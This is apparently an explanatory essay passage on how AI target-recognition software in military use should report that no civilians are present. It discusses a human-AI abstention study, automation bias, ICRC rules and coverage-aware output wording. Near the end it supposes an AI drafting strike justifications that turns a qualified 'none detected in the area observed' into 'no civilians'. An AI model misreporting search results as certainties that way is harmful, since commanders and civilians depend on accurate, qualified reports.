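A report that nobody is present depends partly on records, which supply much of the prior estimate of whether people are there. The US military keeps a no-strike list of protected sites, but the list can be out of date, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* The article describes other sources that can supplement the list, including phone locations and recent photographs from social media or aid groups. Much of this material is scattered across documents, videos and posts, so it is hard to use manually at the speed of targeting.

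According to The Decoder, some targeting experts want software to compare targets automatically with public services such as Google Maps and flag discrepancies for a person to review. This could provide strong evidence of civilians if the map showed a school, for example. A blank space on the map would be much weaker evidence that there are no civilians, since a family sheltering in a warehouse appears on no map and may have switched off its phones.

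### How reviewers respond when software abstains

If the software abstains, a person has to judge the image, and the wording of the abstention can affect that judgement. Bondi, Koster and colleagues studied this in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), using photographs from wildlife cameras in the Serengeti. People had to decide whether an animal was present, and some animals were distant, camouflaged or partly out of frame.

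The software gave each photograph a score between 0 (no animal) and 1 (animal) and referred it to a person when the score fell in a range where people were likely to do better. It referred about 1% of photographs, on which its own accuracy was only 57.7%, compared with 97.8% on the rest.

The researchers showed 80 of the deferred photographs to each of 198 people recruited online. They chose the photographs so that the software's predictions were correct for half of them. Each photograph came with no message, a note that the software had deferred, the software's prediction, or both the note and the prediction.

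People were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% of the time with only the note that the software had deferred. The researchers suggest that the note led people to expect a difficult image and concentrate harder, but they didn't measure how long anyone looked.

Showing the prediction lowered accuracy overall. Compared with no message, the prediction alone raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points when the software was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when it was wrong. The same photographs tended to be hard for both people and the software, so people were often already unsure when the prediction was wrong. People were more likely to follow the software when they had little confidence in their own judgement.

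The even split between right and wrong predictions exaggerates the harm somewhat. If the software were right on 57.7% of the photographs, as it was on deferred images in general, showing its predictions would still lower accuracy through the same two effects, but by about 0.7 points instead of 1.8.

Bondi and colleagues don't expect these exact results to hold for other tasks or for experts. Two specialists who took the same test also did better when they knew the software had deferred, but that sample is too small to support a conclusion. A military analyst works under different pressures and may see hundreds of abstentions in a shift.

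Looking harder at the photographs could help because the animals had left some trace in the image, whereas an image of a rooftop shows no trace of anyone inside. An analyst who receives "unable to decide" about the inside of a house might study the roof for ten minutes and become more confident without learning anything. The system should therefore give its reason for abstaining, so that the analyst knows whether to look again or find another sensor.

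### Who decides, and on what report

The International Committee of the Red Cross recommended in 2021 that states prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and restrict the rest, for example to situations where no civilians are present. That restriction would protect civilians only if someone could establish that none were present, which an empty list of detections doesn't do.

Military officials and weapons makers tend to emphasise that a human decides whether to strike. The Ukrainian drone companies that spoke to Military Times all leave the final decision to an operator. Lt. Gen. Karen Gibson, a former director of intelligence at Central Command, said that a commander will always be responsible. US doctrine has a procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target, but The Decoder describes it as optional. None of this settles whether the software should report negatives at all.

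One option is to have target recognition software report only what it finds and leave all conclusions about absence to people. The software would then never certify an area as empty. But an operator who sees no detection boxes on the screen may still conclude that the area is empty, without knowing which parts of it the sensor covered. A report that nobody was detected is safer than a blank screen if it states its limits.

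| Output | What it claims | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| "None present" | Nobody is anywhere in the area | A prior, a detection probability for every part of the area, and no significant hidden space |
| "None detected in the area observed" | The software searched these places at this time and found nobody | A correct coverage map, plus a measured detection probability if the result is to count as evidence |
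| "Not observed" | The sensor received no usable signal from these places | A correct sensor model |

Suppose a commander thinks there is a 5% chance that someone is on the open ground in an area and, independently, a 20% chance that someone is in its buildings. The chance that anyone is present is then 24%. A drone with a 60% detection probability and no false alarms searches the open ground and finds nobody. The chance that someone is on the open ground falls to about 2%, but the chance that someone is in the buildings stays at 20%, so the chance that anyone is present falls only to just under 22%.

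If the software reported "none present", it would be wrong in more than one in five such cases. "None detected in the area observed" would be accurate, but people could easily misread it if "in the area observed" were dropped. Marking each building "not observed" would show the commander where nearly all of the remaining risk lies.

Later summaries also have to keep the qualifications. Air Force Times reports that Maven uses Claude to draft legal justifications for strikes. If "none detected in the area observed" became "no civilians" in a draft, readers would mistake a search result for a fact about who was there, and they could not tell from the draft that a qualification had been removed.

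Every report that nobody is present also needs to include the time of the last observation. Someone walking at five kilometres an hour covers about 400 metres in five minutes, and a person inside a house can be in the yard within seconds. A display could therefore shrink the area marked "observed" as the last image ages, starting at its outer edge and at every door.
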